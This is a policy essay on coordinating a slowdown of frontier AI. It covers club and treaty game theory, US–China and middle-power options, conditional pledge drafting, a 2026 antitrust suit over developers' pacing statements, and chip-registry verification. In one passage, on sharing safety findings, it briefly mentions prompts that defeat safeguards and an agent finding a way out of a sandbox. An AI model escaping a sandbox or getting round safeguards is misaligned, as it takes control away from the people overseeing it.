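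According to Barrett, these sanctions were credible mainly because members feared "trade leakage". If members alone had cut production, factories and sales would have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members had their own reasons to close their markets to those countries. The treaty also paid developing countries for the cost of complying, which made it fairer to threaten those that stayed out.

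Members of an AI pact could make a similarly credible threat to penalize those who stay out. If members slowed down, customers, investors and researchers might move to developers outside the pact, which would give members a commercial reason to deny those developers chips and keep out their services. Nobody can exclude a state from the safety that other states' restraint provides, but chip-making countries can refuse to sell it chips. That penalty shrinks as the state builds its own chip supply, as China is already doing.

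Barrett reasons that a member can gain no more by cheating than it would by staying out of the club, so a penalty large enough to keep states in should also deter them from cheating. That holds only if the other members discover the cheating.

### Unequal states and a single defector

The ten-state example treats every party as equally important, which is clearly wrong for AI. Suppose instead that two leading states each give everyone 9 by holding back, while the other eight each give 1.5. Each state still gives up 10 by holding back, and the total possible benefit is still 30.

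The two leaders can now make a stable pact on their own. Each gets 18 − 10 = 8 if both join, and neither would continue alone because it would get 9 − 10 = −1. Recruiting more of the other eight states is a poor substitute for including the leaders, because without them at least seven would have to join before any gained, and with seven each would get only 0.5.

The example also assumes that every act of restraint helps, whoever else joins. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, restraint by the others might be worth nothing. Suppose each of ten identical states gets a benefit of 30 if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise. A state that leaves then gets no benefit from the others' restraint and ends up 20 worse off, so states that believe they are in this situation, known as a stag hunt, have no reason to free-ride.

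But a state that doubts the danger can now block everyone. If it thinks joint restraint is worth only 5 to it, joining would leave it 5 worse off. The other nine would gain 20 each, so they could easily afford to pay it more than 5 to join, or they could threaten it with a penalty above 5. If they pay, though, other states may start to profess doubts too. Nordhaus also cautions that, however the gains are divided, some countries can agree on a new division that favors them. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

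A hold-out in an AI race may want to benefit from the safety that others' restraint provides, and also to use that restraint to take their customers or gain a military lead. An environmental free-rider usually cannot gain this kind of advantage, so bringing in an AI hold-out would take a larger penalty or payment.

### Who is indispensable now

A party has to join if the limit would not work without it. A limit on training more capable models needs both the United States and China. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that the two countries host about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity. Together they released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. The leading developers in each country also have to comply, but their governments can compel them.

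Britain, France or Canada could stay out of a pact at first without defeating it, because none has a developer close enough to the frontier to overtake the leaders within months. Their absence would matter more as time passed.

Chip suppliers are also important because AI developers depend on their products. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could not win an AI race itself but could help or hinder almost anyone else who tried. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. If these few places cooperated, the United States and China could keep competitors behind them short of hardware. A rule like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-signatories that comply with its limits would suit Taiwan, since it could keep trading even if its disputed status prevented it from signing.

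A pact among the leaders would have to widen before followers catch up. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match today's frontier in about 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about 4.2. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the times would be 1.3 and 2.6 years. These figures assume that the follower has access to the better algorithms but never gets more chips, so a growing company could catch up sooner. The figures are roughly consistent with the view of Scher and colleagues, who think a developer in another country would need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China halted together.

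Open-weight models can shorten these times. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. A follower that starts from published weights avoids most of the cost of building a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, also open-weight, took about 5 × 10^24.

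Open weights have so far added more users of advanced AI than parties an agreement must include. If the United States and China agreed to stop the publication of model weights above a certain capability, they could cover most of the developers now able to publish such a model. The agreement would need more members as other developers learned to train comparable models, and it could not recall weights already released. An agreement aimed at misuse of existing models would therefore need far more members than one aimed at the next generation.

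### What middle powers could do

Middle powers are states with money, expertise or important industries but no leading AI developer. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them. Since then, several proposals have applied this idea to AI, with very different aims.

ECFR wanted the European Union to start a club with economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share the cost of developing advanced AI and try approaches that the leading companies had neglected. The aim was to guarantee them access to the technology without depending on Washington or Beijing. Such a club might give its members more influence in later negotiations. But if it succeeded, a pact would need the consent of one more frontier developer, which could make restraint harder to arrange.

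Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to form a coalition for restraint without waiting for either superpower. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, the members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The pact would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population.

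The second condition is harder to meet than the first. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a fifth of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet it, the coalition would need India or several other populous countries. Its supporters expect it to grow because each new member adds to the disadvantage of staying out, as happens with the ten-state club once it has enough members.

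Chip supply is the best evidence that such a coalition would have leverage, because the United States cannot build frontier data centres at the present rate without Asian and European suppliers. The State Department has acknowledged this dependence in general terms, saying that "no nation" can secure the foundations of advanced AI alone (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

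The counterargument is that middle powers depend on the United States at least as much as it depends on them. They use American models and cloud services, many rely on American military protection, and their chip companies would lose their best customers in an embargo. Washington could also offer members, one at a time, a better deal outside the coalition. Five of the seven economies that ECFR names have already signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, and A News reports that the European Commission was expected to sign for a sixth. The signatures show how much these governments value access to American technology, though they don't prove that the governments would refuse to join a coalition for restraint.

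The required penalty may also be too large. In the ten-state example, it has to exceed a state's loss from restraint minus the state's own benefit from it. If a superpower thought it would lose 100 instead of 10 by holding back, because it would give up a decisive military advantage, the penalty would have to exceed 97. A government that expected to win such an advantage within a few years might accept severe economic losses in the meantime. Supporters of the coalition accept this and want to form it early, before either superpower becomes that confident.

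Forethought, a research group, starts from the same dependence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the United States needs middle powers to beat China, so they should use that need to bargain for a better position while helping the American side. This is more realistic about existing alliances, but it would give middle powers a share in the race without slowing it. It would also use up their leverage over Washington on something other than restraint.

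Middle powers probably have enough leverage to delay an AI project and to win a place in negotiations. The case that they could force both superpowers to stop is much weaker. Their influence would be greatest if one superpower already wanted a pact and needed their help to bring in the other.

### Where to start

Negotiations could begin between the United States and China, within a club, or at the United Nations. By November 2026 governments had taken steps on all three routes, but none limited AI development.

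| Starting point | Participants | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | United States and China | Talks on testing; an agreed incident channel that was not yet working in mid-November | Followers can catch up |
| Club | United States and nine partners | Signed declaration on supply chains | China is outside, and members promise no restraint |
| United Nations | 22 leaders in a joint appeal | Non-binding call for standards and a possible new institution | Neither leading power has signed |

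The *bilateral route* has the fewest parties, includes the two that matter most, and allows simple reciprocity. But its progress depends heavily on two leaders. According to The Straits Times, when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The newspaper reported that he and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

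Other states may resent a pact that two powers design for them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the institute's draft treaty as more like a defensive alliance of former rivals than a nonproliferation agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons for the time being while asking the rest never to acquire any. States that trail in AI would have little reason to accept a similar bargain, in which they stopped development and the leaders continued.

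The *club route* has the most useful economic tools. The San Francisco Declaration grew out of Pax Silica, which VOA describes as an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, launched in December 2025. Its signatories will set up working groups on supply chains and security, according to A News. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were also expected to sign. Dutch membership would bring in ASML's home government, but Taiwan was not among the ten signatories.

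These states could one day deny chips to anyone who rejected limits on AI. So far they have accepted no such limits themselves, and China sees the group as an exclusive bloc. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the initiative was not meant to isolate any country. If Washington wanted to turn the group into a club for limiting AI, it would have to offer China something in return for compliance, such as better access to chips. An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's would let Beijing earn that access by obeying the limits without joining an American-led group. Washington would find this hard to offer while it regards its chips as a main source of its lead.

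The *United Nations route* has the widest reach. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The endorsers ask companies for mandatory tests before deployment and access for independent evaluators. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, support verification and convene governments when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

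Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also favours that model but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. He hopes the United States and China will join later. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) explains that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. That made the appeal easier to sign, and it is a clear example of starting with many participants and limited commitments.

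Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this route will waste time. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement takes years, while governments could already use European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He would threaten company leaders with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments can enforce their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But a joint commitment has to assure Beijing that American developers have stopped racing, and an American prosecution would not do that.

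A joint commitment can include more parties than a small club without including the whole UN. For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and argues that emissions would still fall if those emitters split between two or three competing treaties. Negotiating with only the largest parties fits AI well, but competing treaties do not, because rival AI blocs might each restrain their own members a little while racing against the others.

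The G20 is close to the recommended size and includes both leading powers. Støre has asked for it to take a larger role under Britain's coming presidency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a chance for Britain to coordinate the middle powers. On November 12, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing methods for testing and evaluating AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Sharing these methods could give a later pact common tests, but it wouldn't pressure anyone to join.

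The best starting point for a limit on frontier training is an agreement between the United States and China, with terms that others can accept when they join. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands should come next, because they can help slow any follower that stays out. Once the agreement exists, the UN can widen its membership and provide common standards. Starting at the UN would give reluctant states more opportunities to weaken the terms before the two leaders had promised anything.

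The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar path. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. Almost every country eventually joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three now have nuclear weapons. The treaty has remained useful without them because one more country getting the bomb does not by itself destroy the others. If one uncontrolled AI system could do that, an AI pact with the same membership record would fail.

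## Writing conditional terms and keeping them lawful

A party may be willing to hold back if others do, but it still has to promise first, and it alone is at a disadvantage until they follow. Good drafting can shorten or remove that period. Diplomats have standard devices for this, which governments could use for AI, but competing companies that use them may break competition law.

### Matching pledges

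If two firms are each waiting for the other to pause first, they can avoid deadlock by both promising to pause on a set date, provided both have signed by then. They also have to agree on how long to pause, and one rule is that every signatory pauses for the shortest period any of them has offered.

Suppose a developer loses 2 units for each week it delays, but the delay reduces a shared risk, which benefits both it and its rival by 1.5 units. A developer that delays alone has a net loss of 0.5 units a week, but if both delay, each has a net gain of 1 unit a week. The table shows the results when developer A offers to delay for eight weeks.

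| B offers | A's offer is unconditional | Both delay for the shortest period offered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | A gets −4, B gets 12 | Each gets 0 |
| 3 weeks | A gets 0.5, B gets 10.5 | Each gets 3 |
| 8 weeks | Each gets 8 | Each gets 8 |

If A's offer is unconditional, B does best by offering nothing. But under the matching rule, B does best by offering eight weeks, and making the offer cannot leave A worse off.

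The rule removes the risk of going first but leaves the temptation to cheat, since B would get 12 instead of 8 by secretly continuing while A kept its word. The rule also lets the most reluctant party set the length of the delay. Drafters can limit that party's influence with tiers, such as two weeks if three of four developers sign and eight weeks if all four do.

### Entry into force

A treaty can use the same idea by stating who must join before it takes effect. In the earlier example of ten states, only a pact of four was stable, and outsiders did better than its members. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten have joined, a state that refuses gets nothing, so it has a reason to join and get 20.

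This works only if the other states would let the treaty fail. Nine states that went ahead without the tenth would still get 17 each, and the tenth would get 27. A state may therefore hold out, betting that the others will rewrite the clause.

A strict clause can also prevent a treaty from taking effect at all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so it has never entered into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, although France and China stayed out until 1992. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States and China, which are indispensable, and by a minimum number of other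 states.

### Which step comes first

Parties that distrust each other can divide a large promise into steps, so that neither risks much at once. With the numbers above, a developer that delays for twelve weeks while its rival secretly races loses 6. If the two check each other every four weeks and stop delaying when they find cheating, the developer loses only 2. The last step is the weakest, because a party that cheats then has no later cooperation to lose.

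The parties still have to agree on what comes first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the mines. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once this system was working.

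Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the system of control separately.

Each side's proposed order put most of the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs, with no fixed date for giving them up. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

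Smaller, paired steps might have helped, such as closing one American plant in return for inspections of one Soviet region. They might also have made no difference, because Stalin's bomb project was already well under way.

The United States and China could have a similar dispute over AI. Amodei wants Washington to seek safety coordination with Beijing while keeping its export controls and strengthening protection against the theft of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could see this as a request to accept both inspections and a permanent disadvantage. A staged agreement could instead grant licences for a set number of chips in return for access to the data centres that use them.

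### Expiry and exit

An expiry date makes it easier to commit when nobody knows how a technology will develop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

A fixed end date can undermine an agreement from the start. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both parties expect to cheat on the last day, when nobody can retaliate. Neither then has a reason to cooperate the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. To avoid this, drafters can have an agreement renew automatically unless a party objects well in advance.

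Exit clauses set the terms on which a party can leave an agreement early. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Since each state judges its own case, the clause mainly gives the others time to respond.

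North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little notice other parties can get. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

In an AI agreement, the notice period for withdrawal should be at least as long as the other parties need to restart frontier training. Suppose it takes five months to reassemble the chips and staff for a training run. A state that quietly prepares and then gives three months' notice gets a two-month head start. Drafters could require five months' notice, keep inspectors in place until that period ends, and let the other parties start preparing as soon as they receive the notice. But a government that fears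 being trapped may refuse to sign an agreement that takes that long to leave.

### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI want to delay their next frontier training runs. Their agreement could contain these terms:

| Term | Wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Each developer delays its next run by the shortest period that any of the four has offered | Making a larger sacrifice than the others |
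| Entry into force | The delay starts for everyone 14 days after the fourth signature, and the offers lapse if any signature is missing on March 1 | Waiting for someone else to start |
| Steps | The first stage lasts two weeks, and the rest follows only if independent evaluators confirm that all four complied | A large loss if someone cheats |
| Renewal | A further delay follows automatically unless a developer objects 30 days before the end | A known last day |
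| Exit | A developer that leaves gives 30 days' notice with reasons, and evaluators stay until the notice ends | A sudden departure |

Under these terms, the four signatories would still lose ground to an outsider, such as Meta or a Chinese developer, that continued during the delay. They could add a clause ending the delay once an outsider's model passed an agreed score, but then any capable outsider could end the pact.

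### Deals made before anyone has won

Rivals can also promise to share what the winner gains. This makes losing less frightening and so weakens the reason to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint becomes easier if the loser keeps a share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the United States and China could agree, while neither knows who will build superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept because a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of having it all.

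A certain 20 percent of the gains and a 20 percent chance of all of them have the same average, so preferring the certain share depends on the first part of the gains mattering more than the rest. A simple way to represent this is to value each share at its square root. The certain 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.20.

Now suppose the deal gives the winner 80 percent and the loser 20 percent. If a government thinks it will win with probability *p*, signing is worth 0.89*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth *p*. Signing is better whenever *p* is below about 0.81. Both governments would therefore sign even if each was 75 percent confident of winning, although they could not both be right.

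Once the race is over, the winner gets 0.89 by honouring the deal and 1 by keeping everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share, and a treaty would offer little protection against a state powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

The parties could reduce this problem by handing something over in advance, such as company shares or control of chips and data centres that the winner would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might help make such promises credible. AI would have to do this before the race was decided, and both governments would have to trust the system enforcing the deal.

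The deal also assumes that governments value power roughly as people value money. A government that expects a victorious rival to destroy it may see a promised 20 percent as worthless.

### A paid matchmaker

Sometimes two developers would both gain from a deal but find it too expensive to arrange. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an independent broker to lower the cost. The broker would find developers with complementary chips, data or technical designs, draw up the terms and check that both sides followed them. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend almost all of it on AI safety research.

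Suppose a deal would bring two developers 100 in total, but arranging it themselves would cost them 120. Each would lose 10, so they would not make the deal. If the broker arranged it for a fee of 30, each would gain 35 and the fee would go to safety research. A developer that later tried to avoid the fee by dealing directly would lose access to future deals, and with only a few frontier developers, the others would probably notice.

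The parties to these deals share resources but do not promise to slow down. Kapelko recognises that the deals would speed up the race by making developers more capable, and sets the fee equal to the extra harm this is expected to cause. To calculate the fee, the broker would need estimates of how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do, which are among the things the parties disagree about most.

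The plan also fails if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable. Let *a* be the help from each unit spent purely on safety, *c* the harm from each unit that speeds up development, and *ρ* the share of spending that speeds up development. The safety fund can outpace the race only if *a*(1 − *ρ*) is greater than *cρ*, which means *ρ* must be below *a*/(*a* + *c*). If *a* is three times *c*, for example, the limit is 75 percent. Above the limit, arranging more deals does not help. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the spending speeds up development, additional deals make matters worse beyond some point.

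Kapelko's preprint is purely theoretical and assumes that large developers would gain much more from deals than they paid in fees. A broker might still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as arranging joint safety tests, which would not directly make anyone's models more powerful.

### What the developers promised in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for developing dangerous models, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

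This condition is defensible because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But the change releases Anthropic from its pledge in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and the word "significant" leaves a lot to judgement. If every developer had the same policy and none was clearly ahead, nobody would pause. A matching pledge, in which each developer promises to pause if its closest rivals do, would cover that case.

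The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, committed no company to anything.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
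3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having evaluators confirm it, without stopping training altogether. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time for safety research.

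The essay is also better evidence of the Hugging Face break-in's influence than anything from OpenAI's other competitors. Amodei names the break-in and AI's growing role in building its own successors as the two developments that convinced him AI had to slow down.

His rivals responded quickly, but promised less than the headlines suggested:

| Who | Response | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators |
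| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right", but thought research was unlikely to slow | None, though he said companies could keep new capabilities from the public |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | None reported |

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman's promise and Musk's doubts. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports Hassabis's support but mentions an additional commitment only from Altman. As reported, none of the replies included a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down.

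Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

### The consumers' lawsuit

The reference to an exemption came from Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he suggested the government mediate talks between developers, or at least permit them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

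On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide, who they say would get less for their money. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

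The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Stan explains that it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign that they meant to go ahead anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but object to companies arranging the slowdown among themselves.

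These reports appeared days after the suit was filed and mention no ruling or formal answer from the companies. A federal class action often takes many months to get past the first motion to dismiss.

The public replies are weak evidence of an agreement. Altman endorsed an opinion and promised to admit evaluators, which he could do without slowing anything, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement, but its signers were employees asking for government action. The talks Lehane confirmed could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed, but the complaint includes no internal documents that would show this.

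The vagueness that makes the September pledges weak as a joint commitment therefore helps the companies in court. If the companies had signed the terms in the worked example, with a common delay, named parties and independent checks, the plaintiffs could easily have proved an agreement.

Safety would then be difficult to use as a defence. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because a company or profession cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

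Regulators have also acted against agreements to limit technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Those cases involved technology that made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology they consider dangerous. The difference is morally important, but the engineers' case suggests a court might give it little weight.

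### Why pace is harder than safety findings

US competition officials have been more welcoming to cooperation on safety than to an antitrust exemption. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq collects their statements. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by established firms to keep out competitors.

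Woodward referred to an April 2014 policy from the Justice Department and the FTC on sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies said properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise competition concerns. They meant technical information, such as the digital traces of an attack and ways to defend against it. Companies were not to use these exchanges to discuss prices, costs, output or business plans.

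AI developers could follow this model when they warn each other that a prompt defeats their safeguards, or that an agent has found a way out of a common type of sandbox. Each company would still decide for itself what to build and when to release it.

Companies that agree on a pace no longer decide it independently. When competitors agree to delay a training run, they limit what they will produce and how soon customers will get a better product, much as a cartel does when it restricts output. Mondaq therefore distinguishes between a company choosing its own pace, which is lawful, and competitors coordinating a slowdown.

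Information about the same model can concern safety or competition. A company that says "Our model helped a tester design a pathogen, and this safeguard stopped it" is sharing a safety finding, while one that says "Our model will be ready in March, and we'll hold it until June if you do" is discussing competition. A meeting can move from one to the other in a few minutes, so companies need an agenda, limits on who attends and a lawyer in the room.

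### Four ways forward

| Route | Could it cover pace? | Protection from private suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | Probably not | None, though a court may find it persuasive | The department can change its position |
| Government-convened talks | Only with a legal basis | Depends on that legal basis | Needs a willing president |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress says so | Yes, within its terms | Allows restraint without requiring it |
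| Regulation of all frontier developers | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | Slow to pass and limited to one country |

In a *business review*, companies describe what they plan to do and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A review would suit joint safety tests or a system for reporting model flaws. It does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs.

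*Government-convened talks* give companies less protection than they might expect, since an official's presence does not make an agreement lawful. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides an exception. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Applying it to AI would be new and would need the support of President Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

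A *statutory exemption* would give companies more certainty. Congress passed a narrow one in 2015 that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. A law on joint research offers weaker protection. If companies notify the government of a research venture, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. That could help with joint safety research but probably not with a pause, because the law generally does not cover promises to restrict other research.

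Critics have good reasons to resist a broader exemption, since developers could cite safety when they mainly wanted to save money. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Amodei's position is also a reason for suspicion. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) points out that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his plan would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newer companies.

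Kanter is right about safety findings, but his argument does not solve the problem of pace. A developer can fix its own product without consulting anyone, but it may lose ground to competitors if it slows down alone. An exemption would remove the legal barrier to a joint slowdown, though it would not compel any developer to join.

*Regulation* that covers every frontier developer deals with both problems. Companies would not need to agree, and a hold-out would have to comply. The companies could also campaign for the law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint lobbying does not violate competition law. Amodei calls such regulation the most effective way to slow development, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative. His November principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

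Some of his critics want regulation as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unrestrained commercial race will lead to the worst outcomes, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. A law would give the decision to elected officials, although developers would still try to influence its terms.

It is best to use business reviews for safety findings now and leave limits on pace to legislation. An American law would not slow Chinese developers, so Congress could write the matching rule into it. A modest limit would apply immediately, and a stricter one would take effect once the president certified that China had adopted an equivalent. China would need some part in defining "equivalent". The state newspaper China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware, described Amodei's plan as a club that wrote its membership rules before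 announcing the guest list, and a condition that only the United States could interpret would invite the same complaint.

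## Checking that the parties comply

A president who had to certify that China had adopted an equivalent limit would want evidence that Chinese developers were obeying it, and Beijing would want the same evidence about American ones. Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that one party makes and the other tests:

1. The party has truthfully described how it used its AI chips.
2. The uses it described obey the rules.
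3. Its known data centres did no other large jobs.
4. It has no hidden data centres.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these tests and will normally pick the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports about known data centres but only 30 percent of hidden ones, a careful cheater builds a hidden one and faces a 30 percent risk of being caught. Money spent on raising the 95 percent rate would be largely wasted.

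### Counting the chips

Each party first declares how many AI chips it has, who owns them and where they are. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up such a registry in less than a year. A party can easily write a false entry, but inspectors can check the registry against the chips they find. If they find 950 chips where it lists 1,000, they can show that the entry is wrong without proving what became of the other 50.

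Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If 5 percent of the chips at a site are missing, checking 60 serial numbers at random will reveal at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, even if the site should hold 100,000 chips. If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same probability.

Labels can mislead inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. To guard against this, inspectors can check in advance who will accompany them and make sure that the machines run.

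Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too costly to use everywhere. Remote video costs less but is easier to fake. They also suggest asking owners, at random and at short notice, to send back a particular chip. An owner who had secretly sold the chip could not do this.

A chip can also help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than the fibre allows. Nobody has to enter the building, and the owner reveals only a rough location.

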